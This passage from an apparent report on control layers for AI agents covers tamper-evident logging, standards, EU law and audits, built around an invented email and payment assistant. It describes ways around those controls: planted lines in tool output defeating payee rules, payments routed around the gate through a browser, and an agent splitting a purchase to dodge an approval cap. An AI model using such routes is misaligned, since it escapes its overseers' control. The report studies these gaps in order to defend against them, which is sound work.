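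An operator can measure recovery before a real incident by fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose in a test copy of the system. For the email assistant, this might mean deleting the address book, sending a payment to the wrong account, or crashing the system after a payment leaves but before the gate records it. After that crash, the system's own records don't show whether the payment went through. If the system tries again, it may pay twice unless each request carries an identifier that lets the bank recognise a repeat, and the same applies to refunds.

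Operators need to practice restoring backups too, and a test should check the restored data as well as whether the process finished. By the rule of three, 30 successful daily tests show only that the failure rate is probably below 10%, and they are weaker evidence if a single hidden fault could affect them all. Operators also need to test a restore without the main account's credentials, since an agent or attacker may have used those credentials to delete everything else.

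## How can the layer's logs be trusted?

After an incident, the control layer's log is often the main evidence of what the agent tried to do and how the layer responded. The layer may also need the log to enforce limits. For example, the email assistant's daily cap depends on the record of earlier transfers. A log can mislead because someone changed it, an event was never recorded, or an entry was false from the start. Cryptography is very good at exposing changes, but it does little about missing or false entries.

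### What a record should contain

Suppose the gate blocks a $300 transfer to a supplier that has already received $800 that day. An entry that reads only "transfer blocked" would be little help to an investigator. A useful one would contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Send $300 to supplier A |
| Evidence the gate used | $800 already sent to supplier A today |
| Policy and version | Daily cap of $1,000, version 7 |
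| Decision | Block |
| Approver | None |
| Time | 14:05:31 on 3 March |
| Actual effect | No money sent |

The version matters because the operator may later raise the cap to $2,000, which would make the block look like a mistake. The actual effect usually needs a second entry because the gate decides before the action runs. If the gate allows a payment and the bank then rejects it, a log of decisions alone would overstate what the assistant has spent.

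Kekatos and colleagues, who tested temporal rules on recorded attacks, propose that every event in an agent's trace should have twelve fields:

- the timestamp and session ID
- the actor, tool and action
- the object and recipient
- the source of the information and its trust domain (how far to trust that source)
- the approval ID
- the state of the system before and after

The fields are meant for checking rules against an agent's history, so they don't include the layer's own decision or the policy version, and an operator would have to add both. The payment amount, which is needed to apply the daily cap, isn't listed either, though it could be worked out from the states before and after the payment.

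The proposal came out of an audit of three collections of agent runs: AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers counted how many runs contained the information that history-based rules need:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
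| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State of the system | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

Kekatos and colleagues argue that the twelve fields are easy to record because the harness has all of them when the agent calls a tool. But an approval field would not have helped in AgentDojo, where it would have stayed empty because users have no chance to approve anything. A company whose agents never ask for approval would have the same problem.

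### Building a hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash, so it depends on all earlier entries.

A toy hash function is enough to follow how this works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the payment in dollars, and keep the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 0:

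| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | 7 × 0 + 300 = 300 | 300 |
| 2 | $800 | 7 × 300 + 800 = 2,900 | 900 |
| 3 | $150 | 7 × 900 + 150 = 6,450 | 450 |

Now suppose someone changes the second payment to $80. The calculation for that entry becomes 7 × 300 + 80 = 2,180, which gives a hash of 180, but the log still contains 900. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

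The forger can replace 900 with 180. The third entry then fails, because 7 × 180 + 150 = 1,410, which gives 410 instead of 450. If the forger replaces that hash too, the three entries agree again, and nothing in the log reveals the change.

The forgery can still be detected if a customer, an auditor or a separate service holds a copy of the original final hash, 450, that neither the agent nor the operator can change. From 1995, the timestamping company Surety created outside copies by printing a hash every week in the classified section of the *New York Times*. An outside copy also exposes a deletion at the end of the log. If the third entry is deleted, the chain is still valid, but it ends in 900 instead of 450.

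The outside copy protects only the entries it covers. If the operator sends out a hash every midnight, an intruder who arrives at 3pm can rewrite every entry since midnight. Sending a hash every minute limits the intruder to the last minute of entries.

The toy function would be useless in practice, because changing $800 to $1,800 leaves the last three digits the same. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, is designed so that finding two inputs with the same hash should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

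### Checking a large log

To confirm that a payment is in a hash chain of a million entries, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from that payment to the latest entry. A Merkle tree reduces this to about 20 hashes.

Take a log with four entries, whose hashes are A, B, C and D. The log combines them in pairs, then combines the pairs:

AB = hash(A, B)

CD = hash(C, D)

root = hash(AB, CD)

The root depends on every entry, so it serves the same purpose as the final hash in a chain. To show that the third entry is in the log, the operator uses an inclusion proof, giving the auditor that entry along with D and AB. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches the root that the auditor already holds, the entry is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries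 needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The auditor doesn't have to read anyone else's payments.

A consistency proof shows that entries have been added to a log without changing the earlier ones. Suppose the auditor holds the root for the first four entries, and the log now has eight. The new root should be the hash of the old root combined with a single hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The operator supplies the hash for entries 5 to 8, and the auditor calculates the root and compares it with the new one. If the operator had altered one of the first four entries, the first half of the new tree would have a different hash and the roots wouldn't match. When the sizes don't divide this neatly, the proof needs a few more hashes.

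A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and give each auditor a different root. Both auditors' checks would pass, and they would discover the problem only by comparing roots. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on both kinds of proof.

### What hashes can't show

An event that was never logged leaves no gap in the hash chain. If the assistant pays someone through a web browser and the layer records only calls to the payment tool, the payment will be missing from the log, but every hash will still be valid.

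Hashes also can't establish that the logged reason for a decision was the real one, only that nobody has changed it since it was logged. An auditor can reapply a written rule that blocked a transfer and get the same answer, but a language model's explanation for blocking one is more text from the model and may not reflect what produced the verdict.

The first entry may be false as well. Suppose a new log starts with a total of $0 for supplier A, although an older system had already sent $800 that day. The gate will allow another $1,000, bringing the real total to $1,800, and every hash will be correct. Timestamps can also be false, because the clock may be wrong or under the operator's control. An outside copy of a hash proves that the entry existed when the copy was made, but not when the event happened.

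Attackers can exploit this. The planted line defeated Kekatos and colleagues' rule on unfamiliar payees because it named the attacker's account in the format of a genuine record. The same trick defeated a similar rule for email recipients, and a tamper-evident log would have preserved the planted lines in both cases.

The email rule already accepted only text returned by a tool, but this was not enough because prompt injections often arrive that way too. The fix was to trust an account or address only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines then fooled either rule, and the rules caught as many of the original attacks as before, with no extra false alarms. The weak and strong versions gave identical results on runs without planted lines, so testing without an attacker would not have revealed the difference. The stronger version would still fail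 against someone who could forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it.

### Making the log complete

The most reliable way to prevent missing entries is to write the log at a gate that is the only route to a tool. If the gate holds the bank credentials and the assistant doesn't, every payment has to go through the gate, which records each request before sending it. This applies Anderson's requirement that nobody can circumvent the monitor to the log. The log will still miss any request that takes a route the gate doesn't cover, and *Governed MCP* at first overestimated its coverage.

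Comparing the log with the receiving service's records can reveal a route around the layer that the operator overlooked. For example, the operator could check the assistant's log against the bank statement each evening. Because the bank keeps its records separately, a payment that appears on the statement but not in the log means that something bypassed the layer or that logging failed. This check finds the gap only after the payment, and it misses actions that leave no record elsewhere, such as reading a local file.

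Sequence numbers expose some deletions, since a jump from 41 to 43 means entry 42 is missing. They don't reveal events that never received a number. They are more useful if the receiving service checks them too. A payment service could refuse any request whose number isn't one higher than the last, so a payment that bypassed the layer would either fail or use up a number that the log doesn't contain.

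### Signed receipts

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a gate that produces a signed receipt for every decision.

AgentBound bases its decisions on three sources: the access that the owner has delegated to the agent, a set of rules signed by the owner, and a description from the website or service of what the action does and whether it is reversible. Each source leads to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and AgentBound applies the strictest one. In one example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its access token permits this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review, so a person has to approve the launch.

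The receipt then goes through these steps:

1. The gate records the action, the exact versions of the policies, each verdict and the final decision. For the owner's rules, it also records a hash.
2. The agent signs the receipt.
3. The gate signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature, and stores it in an append-only log.
4. Later, an auditor checks the signatures, retrieves the old policies and runs the decision again to see whether the result is the same.

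A valid receipt needs signatures made with both the agent's key and the gate's, so the gate alone can't later alter the proposed action and the agent alone can't produce a receipt. But if one company holds both keys, it can create a false receipt with two valid signatures. An action that bypasses the gate produces no receipt. Kaul and colleagues assume that no action does this, that the keys are safe, and that the log is tamper-evident.

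The gate also creates the receipt before the action runs, so the receipt can't record the actual effect. It would help if the bank also signed a record of the payment it made. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark that would measure the share of violations that get through, the share of receipts that pass verification, and the delay the gate adds. They haven't yet published results, so AgentBound is a design with no measured reliability or overhead.

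Rerunning a decision works well for written rules, but an AI judge may give a different answer the second time, as Claude Code's classifier did. The log for such a layer should contain the judge's full input, version and verdict, so that an auditor can confirm that the gate acted on the verdict even if a rerun produces a different one.

### Testing a log

An operator can test a log by damaging a copy on purpose:

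| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes an entry from the middle, then the newest entry | The first breaks the chain, and the outside hash exposes the second |
| Reordering | Swaps two entries | The chain breaks |
| Forgery | Adds an entry and recalculates every later hash | The outside hash exposes the change |
| Crash | Stops the system while it is writing an entry | After a restart, the layer finds the incomplete entry and reports it |
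| Replay | Gives an auditor only the log and the old policies | The auditor reaches the recorded decision |

The tester should try the first three with the agent's permissions and then with an administrator's. The agent shouldn't be able to change the log at all. An administrator probably can, so the tester should check whether someone outside the company notices the change.

The result of the crash test depends on when the layer writes to its log. If it logs a payment only after sending it, a crash in between leaves no record of the payment. It is safer to write one entry before sending the request and another after the bank replies. The operator can then look for entries with no matching reply and check those payments with the bank. The tester should also fill up the log's storage to see whether the layer stops the agent or lets it act without a record. Stopping is usually better for the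 email assistant.

Replay is the most demanding of these tests because it depends on what the log contains as well as whether anyone has altered it. If the log records "cap exceeded" as the reason for a block but omits the day's running total, the auditor can't tell whether the block was correct.

### Privacy and retention

A full log of the email assistant's work would contain much of the personal data the assistant is supposed to protect. One solution is to store the text of emails separately, with tighter access, and put only a hash of each email in the log. The operator can later delete the text without breaking the chain.

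A plain hash doesn't hide a short message well, though. Someone who suspects the message was "Pay Bob $300" can hash those words and compare the two hashes. To prevent this, the operator can add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete the number along with the text. After the deletion, nobody can replay a decision that depended on the message, so the operator has to balance privacy against the need to investigate.

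The right retention period depends on how long harm takes to surface. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, requires a provider that has identified any irreversible harm to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. A leak of personal data, for example, may come to light only months later, when a fraudster uses the data.

### The EU's logging duties

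The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and lending. An ordinary email assistant would usually fall outside this group. In the version of the Act published in 2024, three articles matter most:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
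| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer, which uses the system | Monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least the same minimum period |

Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Both duties to keep logs cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so a company that uses a hosted system should find out which logs it will hold and which it would have to request.

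VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German engineering association, says the logs under Article 12 should help to identify new risks or substantial changes to the system, let the provider monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, its logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

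None of the three articles mentions tamper evidence. A provider could therefore record every required event in a file that its own staff can edit without leaving a trace.

### What the draft standards add

Two standards are meant to fill in the technical detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging for AI systems in general. It describes a typical entry as a timestamp, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. Normal operation, automated monitoring or human oversight can trigger logging. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk and must justify the choice in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how accurate the timestamps are and what the system does if the log runs out of space.

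The draft's requirements on log integrity are fairly loose. It requires an organisation to identify its own security needs and protect its logs, and it lists checks for tampering among the things that logging "can include". A company could meet that wording with a hash chain or something much weaker.

The European draft, EN 18229-1, links logging to the AI Act. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is another reason for a control layer to log the model and policy versions. The draft also counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so the email assistant's log could record that a payment confirmation never arrived, which a list of completed actions would omit.

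Neither standard was ready for companies to rely on under the AI Act in late 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the European version as a final draft. EN 18229-1 was at an earlier stage. CEN, the European standards body, opened it for comment in May 2026 and planned to publish it in May 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard written to support the Act's high-risk rules, on quality management, had been published. Those rules, including the logging duties, start to apply in December 2027.

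To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. Comments from that stage are then held until the next version. If EN 18229-1 takes this route, its first edition could include weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

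## What do standards and laws ask an auditor to check?

Some engineering standards set a maximum failure rate for a protective function. Most standards and laws on AI instead require an organisation to assess risks, run tests and keep records, but let it decide what results are good enough. An organisation can therefore pass an audit against these requirements even if its control layer fails often.

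### Failure-rate targets

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for automatic protection in machines and industrial plants. Suppose a valve has to shut off a chemical tank when the pressure gets too high. Engineers expect dangerous pressure once in 10 years, and the plant's owner will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The valve may therefore fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls in SIL 2:

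| Level | Chance of failure each time, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

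Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Software doesn't wear out, so for software the standard prescribes methods of design, review and testing, which get stricter at higher levels.

A classifier fits this scheme poorly. Its misses don't come from worn parts, and there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Developers train it on examples because nobody can write a complete specification of, say, personal data, so a reviewer has none to check it against. Its miss rate also depends on its input, which an attacker can choose.

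The rates are also far stricter than classifiers can meet. In the invented month from the start of this report, the email assistant's layer missed 10 violations in about 730 hours, or one every 73 hours. SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. With 100 attempted violations a month, the layer could miss only about one violation in 13,700 to meet that limit. By the rule of three, supporting that claim would take about 41,000 independent tests without a miss. The comparison only illustrates the gap, because IEC 61508 covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment and wouldn't apply to a leaked email.

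### AI inside and outside the protective function

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published guidance on AI and functional safety in a technical report called TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. According to the guidance, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

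TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods that engineers can identify. Class III technology had no known adequate methods when the guidance came out. One product can contain technology from several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

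What the AI does matters as much as its class. Applied to the email assistant, the levels of use would look roughly like this:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the protective function | A judge that blocks emails containing personal data |
| A2 | Supports the function without making its decisions | A model that looks for signs that the gate is malfunctioning |
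| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the function | A model that drafts the gate's rules |
| C | Is outside the function but can affect it | The assistant, whose proposals determine how often the gate must act |
| D | Is outside the function and isolated from it | A separate news summariser in a sandbox |

At level D, existing safety methods are enough for any class of AI, but Class III technology has no accepted route to approval at any other level. A company can therefore make its case much more easily if ordinary code, rather than a neural network, enforces the payment cap.

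TR 5469 also describes ways to supervise AI with conventional components. A simple backup can take over when a monitor detects danger, or a supervisor can keep the AI's output within set limits. If the limits are too tight, the AI can do little more than imitate the supervisor, so there is no point in using it. For machines that move, the monitor must also make sure that a safe state is still reachable, the problem that shields solve. The monitor may itself use AI, but then its developer has to consider how independent it is from the main system. Independence matters because AI judges often missed the same actions in Yang's results.

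According to the guidance, tests can't put a hard upper limit on a learned component's error rate, but they can give a confidence interval if the test data are similar enough to what the component will receive in use. The guidance also recommends testing rare but serious events in proportion to their risk. If leaks of medical records made up one violation in 1,000 but half the expected harm, half of the test violations should be such leaks.

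TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements in Part 1. ISO/IEC's scope for that part includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 2 will provide guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The examples are in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026.

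### Safety cases

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers products such as cars that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured document that contains a claim about safety, an argument for that claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. An assessor looks for flaws in the case, and the claim has to hold up under that scrutiny. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a standard road test.

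Here is a small safety case for the email assistant:

- **Claim:** Nobody receives more than $1,000 from the assistant in one day.
- **Argument:** Every payment goes through the gate, the gate has the correct total for each recipient, and it blocks any payment that would take the total above $1,000.
- **Evidence:** The bank statement matches the gate's log, tests show that the total survives a crash, and a proof covers the rule that compares the total with the cap.

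Suppose the assessor finds that the gate applies the $1,000 daily limit to each bank account, and one supplier has two accounts. That supplier could receive $2,000 in a day. All the evidence may be accurate, but the argument wrongly assumes that each recipient has one account. A written argument lets the assessor challenge this assumption, which a list of passed tests could easily hide.

### The EU AI Act

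The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, apart from logging, are in *Article 9*, *Article 14* and *Article 15*. The European Commission publishes their current wording.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, so that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The article doesn't set these thresholds. An auditor can check that the provider chose them before testing and had a good reason for them, but two providers could choose very different ones.

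Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use, override its output and, where appropriate, stop it in a safe state. An auditor could test this by stopping the email assistant after it has paid a deposit but before it has confirmed the delivery. If nobody can then tell what remains to be done, the assistant may not be in a safe state even though it stopped.

The article also requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers showed that an approval prompt is weak evidence of real oversight. An auditor could repeat that experiment by adding harmless but forbidden requests to the normal prompts and counting how many the overseers refuse.

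Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and make the system resilient to outsiders who try to change its behaviour. The provider may achieve robustness through, for example, backup or fail-safe plans. The article sets no minimum accuracy or maximum attack success rate, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

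*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The regulation cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

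Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems may currently need assessment by an outside body. Providers of systems for the other listed uses assess their own systems.

A new European Union prohibition depends on how well a control layer works. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not release a system that can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The EU's examples of such safeguards include runtime prompt guardrails and content filters. To count as adequate, safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Here too, the law gives no figure for what is sufficient.

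### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews that govern its use of AI. Companies can get a certificate for meeting it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including how competent their auditors must be.

Neither standard sets a failure rate for a gate. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* warns that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent "still lacks meaningful runtime controls". For example, an auditor might confirm that a company reviews every change to the email assistant's gate but never test whether the gate blocks a forbidden payment.

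The paper proposes rewriting each broad aim as a specific control. Each control must specify the actor, the action, what it affects, the condition, the decision, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. For example, "purchases need proper oversight" might become "any purchase above €5,000 requires a manager's approval". The evidence would be an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and a log that nobody can alter. An auditor can test that rule, but should also check whether it still serves the original aim. An agent could comply with the rule and still avoid oversight by splitting a €9,000 purchase into two of €4,500.

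In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) says it covers identity, security and interoperability. The same month, NIST published a draft on how software and AI agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. This could help with problems like the overly powerful token in the PocketOS deletion. But this work is early and doesn't yet give auditors a set of tests for a control layer.

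### The Illinois audits

Illinois has gone further than other US states by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits become mandatory on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, which must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance (Cooley, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

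The law also requires developers to disclose their safety practices and report significant incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York have similar rules but don't require the annual audit. Because the Illinois audit concerns compliance, how closely it examines a control layer will probably depend on what the developer has said about that layer. If a company has published a commitment to monitor all its internal agents, an auditor can look for unmonitored ones. A clean audit against a vague commitment may reveal little about how well the monitoring works.

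### A sample audit of the email assistant

An auditor can examine the email assistant's control layer against the four requirements for a reference monitor. Suppose the layer is a gate that holds the passwords for the bank and the mail server. Ordinary code enforces the $1,000 daily cap and the revocation rule, while an AI judge looks for personal data in emails to people outside the approved list. The auditor works on a test copy with a fake bank:

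| Requirement | Claim | Test | Evidence | Reason to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | The gate checks every email and payment before it takes effect | Send every type of request, including retries, scheduled payments and requests during a restart | The gate's log, compared with the mail server's records and the bank statement | One email or payment without an earlier decision to allow it |
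| Non-bypassable | The assistant can reach the bank and mail server only through the gate | List its tools, passwords and network connections, then try to pay or send through each one | The list, with the result of each attempt | The assistant can log in to the bank through a web browser |
| Tamper-proof | Nothing the assistant does can change the gate's rules or records | Use the assistant's permissions to try to change the approved list, cap, totals, revocation flag and log | Copies of the rules and records from before and after the attempts | Adding a contact also adds it to the approved list |
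| Evaluable | The cap and revocation rules are correct, and the judge misses at most 5% of violations | Prove the rules or test them at their limits, and give the judge 300 violating emails its developer hasn't seen | The proof or test results, and the judge's miss rate with a confidence interval | A payment takes the total to $1,000.01, or the interval extends above 5% |

Scheduled payments deserve particular attention because the gate may check for revocation only when the assistant schedules the payment. To test this, the auditor could have the assistant schedule a payment for tomorrow, then revoke its access today. If the gate doesn't check again before the payment goes out, the money will still leave, which breaks the policy. A simple comparison of the log with the bank statement would miss this, because the log will contain a decision to allow the payment.

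One counterexample is enough to fail any of the first three requirements, so the auditor doesn't need to choose a pass mark. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the auditor may have overlooked a route.

Suppose the judge misses 6 of the 300 emails, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.9% to 4.3%, so the judge passes at the company's chosen threshold of 5% but would not have passed at 3%. The auditor also needs the judge's false-block rate.

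This result covers only ordinary violations. The auditor could also pay testers to attack the judge, but would have no agreed standard for how many hours without a successful attack are enough.

The gate could therefore pass the audit on payments while testers quickly find ways to get personal data past the judge. In that case, the company could let the assistant make payments but require a person to approve any email to someone outside the approved list. The audit report should list the exact versions of the assistant, gate and judge.

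### Is it too early for certificates?

Tuan and Sanyal argue for certifying agents before companies use them. They point out that aviation, medical devices and cars have long had standards for checking software before release, while agents in regulated businesses have none. In one of their examples, a Vietnamese bank ran an agent that screened new customers but did not yet rely on its decisions. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation then showed that the cause was a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank would have been liable for the missed matches.

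The proposed certificate applies to one version of an agent, and the verdict can be approved, conditional or rejected. Agents with more autonomy need a higher score. The scheme's developers have to choose the pass marks, because the theory behind it doesn't supply them.

Their pilot also shows how hard it is to write an adequate test. They used AI models to generate 1,800 test scenarios for banks, insurers and other regulated businesses, then measured how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered. Their method, which works from a structured description of an industry and its rules, covered 48.3%, so an agent could pass every scenario without being tested on about half of the requirements. A common alternative based on invented user types covered 33.1%. After a correction for making several comparisons, their method did not clearly beat simply asking a model for scenarios.

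The lack of an agreed attack test is an even bigger problem for control layers. An auditor who runs old attacks might approve a layer that a skilled person could defeat in an afternoon. Developers can also choose an easier test or set a looser threshold, and a buyer who sees only the word "certified" can't tell whether they did. A certificate might then do harm by leading a company to give its agent more access than it otherwise would.

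But this objection applies mainly to learned judges and to claims about attackers. An auditor can object to an unguarded route to the bank, or to a log that the agent can edit, without an agreed pass mark. Outside reviewers can already find problems like these. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened that coverage.

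For now, auditors should probably certify only what they can check clearly, such as whether every known route goes through the gate and whether the agent can change the rules. For an AI judge, the auditor can publish the error rates and describe the attack tests without declaring that the judge passed. Buyers could then decide whether a 2% miss rate is acceptable for their own emails. This would be less convenient than a single certificate, but it would give buyers information that a pass mark chosen by the developer would hide.
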